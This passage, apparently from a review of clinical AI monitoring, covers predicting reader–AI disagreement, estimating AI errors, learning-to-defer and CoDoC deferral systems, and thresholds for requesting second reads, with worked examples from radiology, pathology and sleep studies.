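Later studies have predicted disagreement in other specialties, though not always about a diagnosis. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) predicted how closely annotators' outlines of a skin lesion would match. Its dataset contains 2,394 magnified photographs of lesions and 5,111 outlines, usually two per photograph, drawn by 15 annotators. The Dice score measures agreement, from 0 when two outlines do not overlap to 1 when they coincide. The best of 13 networks predicted this score from the image alone with an average error of 0.108.

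The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the network's squared errors imply that it explained roughly 45% of the variation. That is far more than any advance predictor explained in HealthBench, and it fits Borgohain and Mariathas's suggestion that disagreement about images is easier to predict. But two dermatologists can draw different outlines and still agree that a lesion is a melanoma. Annotators who used the same drawing tool also tended to match better, so some of the mismatch came from the tools, and the photograph doesn't show which tool was used.

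Annotators agreed slightly less on malignant lesions than on benign ones, with average Dice scores of 0.753 and 0.791. Abhishek and colleagues used this difference by training diagnostic models to predict annotator agreement as well as the diagnosis, which raised the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) by 4.2%.

A model can also predict disagreement without being trained on examples of it. In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage*, Xu, Azam and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a lung cancer slide that carry PD-L1, a protein doctors consider when deciding on immunotherapy. Small differences near the 1% and 50% cut-offs can change a patient's treatment. The researchers measured how much the 15 estimates varied on each slide. Three pathologists scored the same slides without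 seeing the AI's output or one another's scores.

On 114 slides outside the training data, the spread among the models correlated with the disagreement among the pathologists (0.71). It also correlated with the AI's own error (0.77), so it can also help check the AI. The slides all came from one centre. In the full set of 154, the pathologists' average score was below 1% on 70 slides. When almost no tumour cells carry the protein, every estimate is close to zero, and this alone may produce part of the correlation.

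In sleep medicine, several experts sometimes score the same recording, assigning each 30-second stretch to one of five stages. The stage itself is a strong clue to whether they will disagree. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) includes a dataset in which all five scorers agreed on only 12.09% of stretches of N1, the lightest stage of sleep. *aSAGA* (2023) compares the output of a group of models with the votes of ten scorers. It treats the share of scorers who chose a stage as that stage's probability, then applies the same uncertainty formulas to those shares and to the models' output. *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) also compares models' stage probabilities with the combined opinion of human scorers.

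*Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), another sleep study, had a new scorer rescore 31 recordings, including 21 chosen because the AI and the original scorer agreed poorly on them. The new scorer saw neither the AI's output nor the original scores. The average kappa was 0.54 between the two human scorers and 0.59 between the original scorer and the AI. On eight recordings, the two humans agreed with each other better than the original scorer had agreed with the AI, so these are more likely to be AI errors. The other 23 may have been hard to score. Predicting only AI–reader disagreement would not separate likely AI errors from hard recordings, but also predicting disagreement between readers might.

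### A model trained on disagreement with AI

In *CheXthought*, published in April 2026, Sharma and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text, to predict disagreement among human readers and between readers and AI from a chest X-ray. Their data include 22,712 X-rays with 2 to 36 readings each, by radiologists and trainees around the world. For each finding on each image, they calculated the share of readers who disagreed about it. They also ran three other vision-language models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, and calculated how often these differed from human readers and from one another. They tested the trained model's predictions on 300 X-rays kept out of training.

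| Finding | AI–reader, observed | AI–reader, predicted | Reader–reader, observed | Reader–reader, predicted | AI–AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 44.1% | 50.4% | 26.4% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 42.5% | 39.2% | 29.8% | 38.3% | 45.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 38.4% | 45.3% | 30.8% | 38.2% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 34.0% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 35.2% | 20.9% |
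| Lung opacity | 31.1% | 38.4% | 32.5% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 28.5% | 32.4% | 35.1% | 36.9% | 33.1% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 27.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Consolidation | 23.8% | 20.3% | 32.7% | 34.7% | 24.5% |
| Pneumonia | 20.0% | 23.3% | 32.6% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Overall | 32.3% | 35.1% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |

The predicted averages were 4.2 percentage points too high for reader–reader disagreement and 2.8 points too high for AI–reader disagreement. A model that predicted 36% for every image would do as well on this measure, but it could not help a hospital choose which images to send for a second read. The paper reports neither an AUC nor an image-by-image comparison, so the rates for each finding are the most detailed check available.

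The reader–reader predictions fail this check. The model predicted the most disagreement for "No finding", which had the lowest observed rate. Across the nine findings, the rank correlation between predicted and observed rates is −0.6, and the predictions are off by an average of 6.1 points. Predicting the model's overall average of 36.0% for every finding would have reduced the average error to 4.5 points.

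The AI–reader predictions are much better. They put the nine findings in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and are off by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 7.2 for guessing 35.1% for every finding. This is weak evidence that the model can predict disagreement on individual images, since it could have learned a typical rate for each finding without using the differences between images.

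The observed reader–reader rates also have problems. Readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and half of the readings took more than five, so several readers of an image may have followed the same report. Pneumothorax had the highest disagreement rate on the 300 test images, 37.6%, but the best agreement of any finding in the full dataset, with a kappa of 0.92. Because readers reported a pneumothorax in less than 2% of all readings, that kappa implies that two readers differ on about three images in 1,000. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so 37.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often radiologists usually disagree about a pneumothorax.

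The three overall observed rates are almost equal, but they differ by finding. On atelectasis, the AI models disagreed with one another at a rate of 52.9%, and the readers at 30.8%. On pneumothorax, the readers disagreed more, at 37.6% against 20.9% for the models. The images may explain some of these differences, because the researchers took the observed AI–reader and AI–AI rates from 604 X-rays in two other public collections.

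The AI–reader and AI–AI disagreement rates do come from the same images, so they are safer to compare. On "no finding", the AI models' disagreement rate was 24.4% with one another and 44.1% with the readers. The models must often have agreed on a label that the readers rejected. A hospital that ran several AI models and trusted every label they agreed on would miss those disagreements.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the AI–reader predictor was trained on labels of where the older models disagreed with readers. The predictor receives the image without the AI's label, so it has to infer what that label will be. If readers split 70/30 on an image and a new AI gives the minority label where the old one gave the majority label, the chance of disagreement rises from 30% to 70%, but the prediction stays the same. The training labels also pooled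 three AI models, so a hospital that uses a single diagnostic model would need new labels even if none of the three had changed.

An estimate of how readers would split doesn't depend on the AI, so a hospital that replaces its diagnostic model could keep using the estimate and recalculate 1 − p from the new model's labels.

Moving a predictor to another hospital is also risky. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes methods for estimating how well vision-language models agree with reference labels at a hospital that contributed no data. There, using the other hospitals' data to choose among similar methods could do worse than fixing one in advance. One reader checked 150 X-ray studies from a sample rich in errors and found mistakes in 21.3% of the AI results estimated to be in the highest-risk groups and 13.3% of those in the lowest-risk groups. Different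 statistical procedures gave conflicting results for that gap.

### Choosing whom to ask

The relation 1 − p describes a reader picked at random, but a hospital sends a second read to a particular person. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) proposed choosing an expert who is likely to disagree with the AI. They start with an AI trained on the past decisions of a group of experts and a record of who made each decision.

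For a new case, the method estimates how the AI's output would change if one expert's past decisions had counted slightly more in training. Suppose the AI gives a 60% probability that a finding is present and labels it positive. More weight on Dr A's decisions would raise the probability, and more weight on Dr B's would lower it. The hospital therefore asks Dr B, who has tended to decide against the AI's label on similar cases. If the AI's label is negative, the hospital asks the expert whose decisions would raise the probability the most. If no expert's decisions would move the probability away from the label, the system can recommend going without a second opinion.

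An influence function estimates each expert's effect on the AI without the slow process of retraining it once for every expert. The method gives one expert's decisions a weight of 1 + ε and everyone else's a weight of 1, then calculates the derivative of the AI's probability with respect to ε at ε = 0. By the chain rule, this derivative combines how much the probability changes with each of the AI's parameters and how much each parameter changes with the extra weight. A large negative value means that the expert's decisions move the AI towards a negative label.

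They compared this with the simpler approach of training a separate model of each expert and asking the expert whose model's prediction differs most from the AI's label. That approach needs enough past decisions from every expert to train their model, while the influence method needs only one shared model.

The test data were ratings of the quality of colposcopy images (magnified views of the cervix), not diagnoses. Six physicians rated the same 98 images and disagreed with each other on 66% of them. The researchers tested the methods only on those images, so at least one physician always disagreed with the AI, and the task was to name one who did. The influence method named one correctly 72% of the time and the separate models 64%. When the AI's label was negative, which was less common, the figures were 69% and 50%.

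The comparison covers about 65 images, so the overall difference is roughly five images. The test also excludes images on which all six physicians agreed, so these figures do not show how often the method would lead a hospital to seek a dissenting opinion where none exists.

Knowing who the reader is may not improve the prediction much. Raghu and colleagues cite a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If most disagreement comes from the same inconsistency that makes radiologists disagree with themselves, one radiologist's past decisions will add little to what the image already shows.

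A physician who is likely to disagree is also not necessarily a better judge. If Dr B rejects nearly every image of a certain kind, the hospital learns little about the patient from another rejection. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the second opinions would improve decisions, and they name studies with human users as future work. They found that the influence method spread requests more evenly across the six physicians than the separate models did, which would make it easier to staff.

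## Estimating whether the AI is wrong and whether a clinician would do better

A hospital can estimate the probability that the AI's label is wrong instead of predicting what a reader will say. It can do this with an auxiliary model called a prediction quality model, which is trained on past cases where the AI's label matched or contradicted a reference standard. This model doesn't need to learn a particular reader's habits, but every training case needs a reference standard, which is harder to obtain than a reader's decision.

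### The AI's own confidence

Most diagnostic models calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each finding and label the finding present if the score passes a threshold. If the scores are well calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, each score gives the chance that its label is wrong. A "present" label with a score of 0.95 is wrong 5% of the time, and one with a score of 0.55 is wrong 45% of the time. The further a score is from 0.5, the more reliable the label.

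Poor calibration can ruin this ranking. Suppose developers train an AI on a set of images, half of which show a disease, and its scores are well calibrated on such images. A hospital then uses it on patients of whom only 5% have the disease. In training, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that the disease was present. The hospital's patients start with odds of 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score now means odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of disease, and the "present" label is wrong 68% of the time. By the same calculation, a patient with a score of 0.1 has a 0.6% chance of disease, which is also the chance that the "absent" label is wrong. Both scores are 0.4 away from 0.5, but the "present" label is wrong more than 100 times as often.

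The hospital can correct this by recalibrating the scores on its own cases, which turns 0.9 into 0.32 and 0.1 into 0.006. But recalibration cannot separate two images with the same score. If "present" labels with a score of 0.9 are wrong on 5% of ordinary X-rays and 30% of bedside ones, a prediction quality model needs an input for how the X-ray was taken.

### An early error predictor

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *CheXbreak*, combined the AI's score with patient data to predict errors on chest X-rays. They ran ten of the best models from a public competition on 700 X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled for five findings. In one example, an AI gave edema a score of 0.123, below the threshold of 0.5, so it labelled edema "absent". The radiologists had marked edema as present, so the error predictor's training label for this case is "misclassified". The reference standard is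 the radiologists' reading of the same X-ray, which could itself be wrong.

The error predictor combines many small decision trees and uses the AI's score for the finding, the patient's age and sex, and three facts about which views the study contains. Its AUC averaged 0.881 across the ten AIs and five findings, with averages of 0.961 for consolidation, 0.924 for edema, 0.892 for pleural effusion, 0.835 for cardiomegaly and 0.794 for atelectasis. Adding the AI's scores for the other four findings made no difference.

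The distance between the score and the threshold had an average AUC of only 0.751, and the patient and view data alone had 0.595. Because those data were such weak predictors, much of the improvement over distance probably came from using the score differently. In the paper's example, the threshold for consolidation is 0.2. If the scores were well calibrated, a "present" label from a score of 0.25 would be wrong 75% of the time, and an "absent" label from a score of 0.15 would be wrong 15% of the time. Both scores are 0.05 from the threshold, so distance alone can't distinguish them, but a trained predictor can learn the difference.

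Chen and colleagues then tried to correct the AIs automatically by reversing the labels most likely to be wrong. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. To avoid lowering the score, they reversed labels only if, in the training data, more of the labels to be reversed were wrong than right, and at least as many were wrong as right among patients with the disease. The average F1 score rose by 0.008 for consolidation, the largest improvement, and by 0.003 for edema. It did not rise significantly for any other finding.

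Automatic reversal introduces an error whenever the suspect label is correct, so a high AUC was not enough. If one in four suspect labels is wrong, reversing all of them creates three errors for each one it fixes. A second reader can leave the three correct labels alone, so a predictor that is too imprecise for automatic correction may still be useful for choosing which cases get a second read.

The study has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. The AIs had been exposed to 200 of the 700 imaging studies during training, and the researchers didn't test the error predictor on another hospital's images.

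The method also requires the AI's score. Some products provide one, and in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) investigated using a brain haemorrhage detector's confidence score as a threshold for clinical use. Other products give only a yes or no. For these, more recent work has used other models to examine the image.

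### Checking a closed product with five other models

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which needs only the AI's final label. A preprint appeared in May 2025 and a journal version in *npj Digital Medicine* that October. The preprint tests the method on an FDA-cleared commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, whose inner workings are secret.

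The researchers trained five neural networks of different designs to detect haemorrhage, using 18,370 head CT scans from a public competition. When a new scan arrives, the commercial detector and the five networks each label it, and the software counts how many networks gave the same label as the detector.

| Detector's label | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
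| Haemorrhage present | All five match | Three or four match | None, one or two match |
| Haemorrhage absent | All five match | One to four match | None match |

When confidence decreases, the radiologist ignores the detector's label and reads the scan as usual. The researchers set these cut-offs with advice from radiologists, after looking at the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. They apparently used the evaluation scans for this, so the results may be somewhat inflated.

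The evaluation covered 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, according to the preprint's counts. It missed 532 haemorrhages and reported 60 that did not exist. At least one of the five networks disagreed with the detector on 454 of the 592 errors, and all five made the same mistake on the other 138.

Fang and colleagues describe those 138 as 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats the figure. The 4% is a share of all scans, most of which the detector had labelled correctly. The 138 make up 23% of the detector's errors. In 117 of the 138, the patient had a haemorrhage that the detector and all five networks missed.

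One dissenting network is usually not enough to decrease confidence, so the system flags far fewer than 454 errors. The reported gains in accuracy imply that it flags about a third of the false reports and a fifth of the missed haemorrhages. The researchers resampled the scans to simulate three levels of prevalence, and their percentages translate into roughly these numbers per 1,000 scans, if the false-alarm rates are shares of all scans:

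| Per 1,000 scans | 30% have a haemorrhage | 15% have a haemorrhage | 5% have a haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages the detector misses | 121 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed haemorrhages flagged | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Correct "absent" labels flagged | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| False reports by the detector | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| False reports flagged | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Correct "present" labels flagged | 9 | 5 | 1 |

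At 5% prevalence, only about 46% of the detector's "present" labels are correct. Correcting the flagged ones would raise this to 63%, the 38% relative improvement that the preprint reports. Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on "present" labels are worthwhile at all three prevalence levels, but flags on "absent" labels only at 30%. They judge this by comparing the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, which gives a missed haemorrhage no more weight than an unnecessary review. At 5% prevalence, a hospital might well accept having a radiologist review about 18 flagged "absent" labels to find four missed haemorrhages.

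These results come from a retrospective simulation in which the researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. They also depend on knowing the local prevalence. Stanford Medicine associates the benefit for "absent" labels with emergency departments. But among the 8,935 scans counted in the preprint, 34.8% of inpatient scans had haemorrhages, compared with only 6.5% of emergency scans.

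The five networks and the detector tended to fail together on tiny haemorrhages and on features that resemble blood, such as calcification. Full agreement could therefore reassure a radiologist about the kind of scan that is easy to get wrong. CheXthought's AI models also agreed on labels that readers rejected. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that every new use requires its own labelled training data.

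A second model's agreement is also of little use if that model is poor at the task. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025) gave 234 chest X-rays to two general-purpose AI models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was right on 77.6% of the 170 cases where GPT-4 agreed with it and 75% of the 64 where GPT-4 disagreed, so GPT-4's agreement was almost no help in predicting whether Claude was right.

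### Learning to defer

A hospital that could predict the AI's errors perfectly would still not know whether a clinician would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of an AI that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A system that uses only the AI's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should handle them.

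An older method, rejection learning, lets the AI decline to decide a case for a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the penalty is the loss from the clinician's decision on that case. If s is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't, the total loss is Σ[(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × clinician's loss]. The two methods are equivalent if the clinician's expected loss is the same on every case.

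Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyse a version in which every error costs 1. The loss is then the probability that whoever makes the decision is wrong:

L = P(AI decides and is wrong) + P(clinician decides and is wrong)

To minimise it, the system should defer whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the AI. Suppose a department has 100 images of each of four kinds and enough staff to read 200 of them:

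| Kind of image | AI is right | Clinician is right | Deferring the least confident 200 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | AI decides | AI decides |
| B | 60% | 50% | Clinician decides | AI decides |
| C | 60% | 85% | Clinician decides | Clinician decides |
| D | 90% | 97% | AI decides | Clinician decides |
| Expected errors in 400 images | 95 if the AI decides all | 78 if the clinician decides all | 80 | 63 |

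The AI's confidence is equally low for B and C, but the clinician helps only with C. Sending B to the clinician adds ten errors. The system should also defer D, on which the AI is usually right, because the clinician is right even more often. In this example, deferring cases based on the AI's confidence leads to more errors than having the clinician read everything.

A hospital can account for the clinician's time by adding an amount c to the loss for every deferred case. The system then defers only if the clinician's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by at least c. With c = 0.1, it would defer case C, where the difference is 25 percentage points, and keep case D, where it is 7.

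To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the AI one extra output, "defer", alongside its possible labels. Each training case needs an image, the correct label and the clinician's decision. The training loss is:

−log(probability of the correct label) − [clinician was right] × log(probability of "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always rewards the correct label, but rewards "defer" only on cases the clinician got right. For an image of kind C, the ideal outputs for the two labels and "defer" are proportional to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.85, or 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46 when scaled to add up to 1. The output for "defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the clinician.

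Training the AI and the deferral rule together also allows the AI to specialise. If the AI is too simple to learn every kind of image, joint training can fit it mainly to the kinds that the clinician gets wrong, whereas training it alone would fit it to all of them.

In the early experiments, Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data, and Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with simulated experts. Neither study involved clinicians deciding real cases. Hospitals also can't normally retrain a commercial AI to add a "defer" output.

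### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a deferral system for an AI that the hospital cannot change. CoDoC's only input is the AI's score. To learn when to defer, it needs past cases that each include the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the reference standard.

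Deferring to the clinician changes the result only when the clinician would contradict the AI. If the AI's score is above its threshold, deferral removes the false alarms that the clinician would dismiss but loses the true cases that the clinician would miss. If the score is below the threshold, deferral gains the cases that the clinician would find but adds the clinician's false alarms. CoDoC estimates how common each of these outcomes is at every score and defers where the gains outweigh the losses, usually in a band around the threshold. The hospital chooses how to weight sensitivity (the true positive rate) against specificity (the share of healthy patients labeled healthy).

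A simpler method is to try many bands and keep the one with the best results on past cases, but with few cases, several bands may do equally well. CoDoC avoids such ties by smoothing the distribution of scores, so that each case also counts a little towards nearby scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there were many past cases, and smoothing did better when there were few.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The researchers also tested CoDoC on two American datasets. They ran it at several settings, and the table shows those that favoured specificity. For the second American dataset, it shows the only setting reported.

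| Mammograms | Who reads deferred cases | Sensitivity: clinicians → CoDoC | Specificity: clinicians → CoDoC | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% → 68.3% | 96.1% → 96.9% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| England | First reader only | 62.7% → 64.4% | 92.8% → 96.5% | 1 → 0.15 |
| United States, dataset 1 | One reader | 50.0% → 50.0% | 88.0% → 91.2% | 1 → about 0.5 |
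| United States, dataset 2 | One reader | 96.7% → 96.7% | 84.5% → 90.9% | 1 → about 0.5 |

With double reading of the deferred cases, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The preprint's abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but the specificities in its results imply about 20%, from roughly 38 to 31 per 1,000. The number of human reads fell by two thirds because the AI alone would have decided the cases of about two women in three.

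Dvijotham and colleagues also state that deferring to the first reader alone was more accurate than double reading, while requiring 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, specificity was slightly higher than with double reading (96.5% against 96.1%), but sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

The first American dataset is a harder test, because the AI was not trained on that population and was less accurate there. After tuning on local cases, CoDoC still beat both the AI and the readers. The second dataset has only about 30 cancers in its test set, so at 96.7% sensitivity CoDoC caught about 29 of them. One more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by more than three points.

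For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The X-ray determines who needs a genetic test on sputum, which was the reference standard. Five commercial AIs had read all the X-rays. For three of them, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone without a significant loss of sensitivity. CoDoC cut false positives by about 4% to 13% for these three AIs and required one human read for every three or four people.

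CoDoC did not improve on the other two AIs, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To test whether a better rule could have, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate bands and trained it on the test cases themselves. It still barely improved on the AI. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before deciding whether to use deferral.

The check applies only to rules that use the score. CoDoC always makes the same decision for two X-rays with the same score, even if radiologists read one well and the other poorly. A second model that examines the image might distinguish them.

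All the CoDoC results are retrospective. The researchers used clinicians' past decisions and assumed that the clinicians would decide the same way with CoDoC in place. But a reader who receives only deferred mammograms would see a higher proportion of difficult images and might recall more women. The calculation also assumes that clinicians read without seeing the AI's output.

CoDoC sends each deferred case to a fixed reader or procedure. In a larger department, the system could choose among several readers who differ in accuracy and cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how theorists have extended Mozannar and Sontag's loss to this problem. It also points out that the guarantee behind the original loss assumes a model that can represent any rule. With a more limited model, even when there is only one expert, training may fail to find an error-free combination of AI and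 expert that exists.

### Three targets for one X-ray

To compare the three targets, suppose that an AI finds no pneumothorax on an ambiguous X-ray. The estimates for this image and the reader on duty are invented:

| Question | Estimate | Data needed for training | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the reader disagree? | 40% | AI's label and reader's decision | Whether to display the finding for the reader to confirm |
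| Is the AI wrong? | 15% | AI's label and reference standard | Whether to check the AI's label |
| Would the reader be right? | 61% | Reader's decision and reference standard | Whether this reader should decide instead of the AI |

A disagreement model would flag this label. A prediction quality model probably would too, because 15% is a high risk of missing a pneumothorax. But a deferral system would not give the case to this reader, who has a 61% chance of being right, compared with the AI's 85%. The hospital should look for a reader who is better at interpreting such images, or order a CT scan.

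For a yes/no finding, the three estimates also determine how likely each of the four outcomes is. Let d be the probability of disagreement, q the probability that the AI is wrong and r the probability that the reader is right. The probability that only the reader is right is (d + q + r − 1)/2, which is 8% here. The other outcomes follow by subtraction:

- Only the AI is right: d − 8% = 32%
- Both are wrong: q − 8% = 7%
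- Both are right: r − 8% = 53%

If the reader disagrees, the AI is four times as likely as the reader to be right (32% against 8%). If the reader agrees, the chance that both have missed a pneumothorax is still about 12% (7 in 60). A hospital that trains three separate models may get inconsistent estimates. If the estimated probability of any of the four outcomes is negative, at least one of the models is wrong about that image.

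## Choosing a threshold: errors caught against reads added

Whichever estimate a hospital uses, it has to decide how high the score must be before an image gets a second read. A lower threshold catches more errors but takes more of the clinicians' time.

### How many flags, and how many are right

If d is the share of AI predictions that readers disagree with, and TPR and FPR are the disagreement model's true and false positive rates, then:

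share flagged = d × TPR + (1 − d) × FPR

In the Vietnamese chest X-ray data of Sanchez and colleagues, d averaged 5.34% across 20 findings. Readers would therefore disagree with about 53 of every 1,000 predictions, and a model with a TPR of 80% would flag 43 of them. The number of false flags depends on the FPR:

| Disagreement rate | FPR | Correct flags per 1,000 predictions | False flags per 1,000 predictions | Share of flags that are correct |
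|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.34% (average finding) | 1% | 43 | 9 | 82% |
| 5.34% (average finding) | 3% | 43 | 28 | 60% |
| 5.34% (average finding) | 10% | 43 | 95 | 31% |
| 1.2% (pneumothorax) | 3% | 10 | 30 | 24% |

The first three rows describe three different models, because lowering one model's threshold would raise its TPR as well as its FPR.

The rarer the disagreement, the lower the FPR must be to keep the same share of flags correct. Half of the flags are correct when the FPR equals d × TPR/(1 − d), where d is the disagreement rate. At a TPR of 80%, that FPR is 4.5% for the average finding and just under 1% for pneumothorax.

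Each prediction covers one finding on one image, so 1,000 predictions about 20 findings cover 50 X-rays. At an FPR of 3%, the model would raise 71 flags, or 1.4 per X-ray. If the flags were independent, more than three quarters of the X-rays would have at least one. Real flags would probably cluster on difficult images, but a hospital that re-read every image with any flag could still re-read most of them. If it sent only pneumothorax flags for a second read, it would re-read about 4% of the images.

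### What a second read changes

A correct flag does not mean the reader has made an error. A second read helps only if the second reader corrects a wrong first decision, and it does harm if they overturn a right one.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of both effects from a reader study. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks, and their decision was final. The first reader was an AI in about half of the readings and a radiologist in the rest.

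| First decision | Readings | Changed by the second reader | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) | Cancer found |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) | False alarm removed |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) | Cancer missed |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 55 (6%) | False alarm added |

Overall, the second reads added seven cancer detections and removed 138 false alarms. These results may not hold in ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer and readers can usually compare the current mammogram with earlier ones.

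Second readers may correct even fewer errors on the cancers that first readers tend to miss. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second reader with an AI and had pairs of readers arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. Among the women screened, 371 had cancers that were found only after the screen, either between rounds or at the next round three years later. The first reader or the AI had recalled about 124 of these 371 women, but only about 31 were still recalled after arbitration.

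In their earlier simulation, Sharma and colleagues found a similar share. The AI flagged 111 interval cancers, and double reading with the AI recalled 27 of them. But the simulation's design partly determined this result. If a case had not gone to arbitration, the simulation reused the second reader's original decision, which agreed with the first reader's.

The net benefit of a second read combines these chances with the harm of each kind of error. Let e be the chance that the first decision is wrong, c the chance that the second read corrects a wrong decision, and o the chance that it overturns a right one. Let H be the harm of leaving the error in place, N the harm of a new error and k the cost of the read, all in the same unit. Then:

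net benefit = e × c × H − (1 − e) × o × N − k

If a programme uses arbitration, c and o should describe the outcome after arbitration, and k should include the arbitrator's time.

In this invented example, a reader has found no pneumothorax. The hospital measures harm in reads, so the second read itself counts as k = 1. It considers a missed pneumothorax as bad as 100 extra reads and a false alarm as bad as five. The second reader corrects 60% of misses and overturns 2% of right decisions. If the chance of a miss is 5%, the second read avoids 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm and adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 5 ≈ 0.1 through false alarms. Subtracting that 0.1 and the 1 for the read leaves a net benefit of 1.9. If the chance of a miss is 0.5%, the second read avoids only 0.3 units, and the net benefit is −0.8.

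False flags cost more than time, because a second reader can overturn the right decisions that they single out. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reader is wrong in 20% of disagreements with the AI and 1% of agreements. With the same second reader, the three models for the average finding would give these results per 1,000 predictions:

| Policy | Second reads | Errors corrected | New errors |
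|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at an FPR of 1% | 52 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Flags at an FPR of 3% | 71 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Flags at an FPR of 10% | 137 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Re-read everything | 1,000 | 12.1 | 19.6 |

Raising the FPR from 3% to 10% adds 66 reads, which correct 0.4 errors and create 1.3. Re-reading everything also creates more errors than it corrects. Re-reading everything could still be worthwhile if most of the new errors were false alarms and most of the corrected ones were misses, or if arbitration stopped second readers from overturning so many correct decisions.

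### When a second read is worth requesting

A hospital should request a second read when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of the read plus the expected harm of new errors:

e × c × H > k + (1 − e) × o × N

Solving for e gives the threshold:

e > (k + o × N)/(c × H + o × N)

In the pneumothorax example, the threshold is (1 + 0.1)/(60 + 0.1), or 1.8%. It applies to the chance that the first decision is wrong, so a hospital that has only a disagreement score must estimate from past cases how often decisions with that score were wrong.

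The more urgent the finding, the greater the harm of missing it, and the effect on the threshold depends on what the first reader decided. If the reader marked the finding absent, the second read might correct a miss. If the reader marked it present, the second read might create one. With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds are:

| Harm of missing the finding, in reads | Re-read an "absent" decision if its chance of error exceeds | Re-read a "present" decision if its chance of error exceeds |
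|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 85% |

For an urgent finding, the hospital should therefore re-read "absent" decisions readily and "present" ones rarely. A single threshold would result in second reads for too few "absent" decisions or too many "present" ones.

Arbitration of the AI's recalls shows this trade-off in real decisions. Warren and colleagues report that arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, but also 93 of its correct ones, so they avoided about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer they dismissed. If missing one of those cancers is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, recalling all the women whose recalls were overruled would have been better. This ratio probably overstates the harm of overruling the AI, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 dismissed cases with a known cancer location,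 and further tests might not have found the cancer in those cases.

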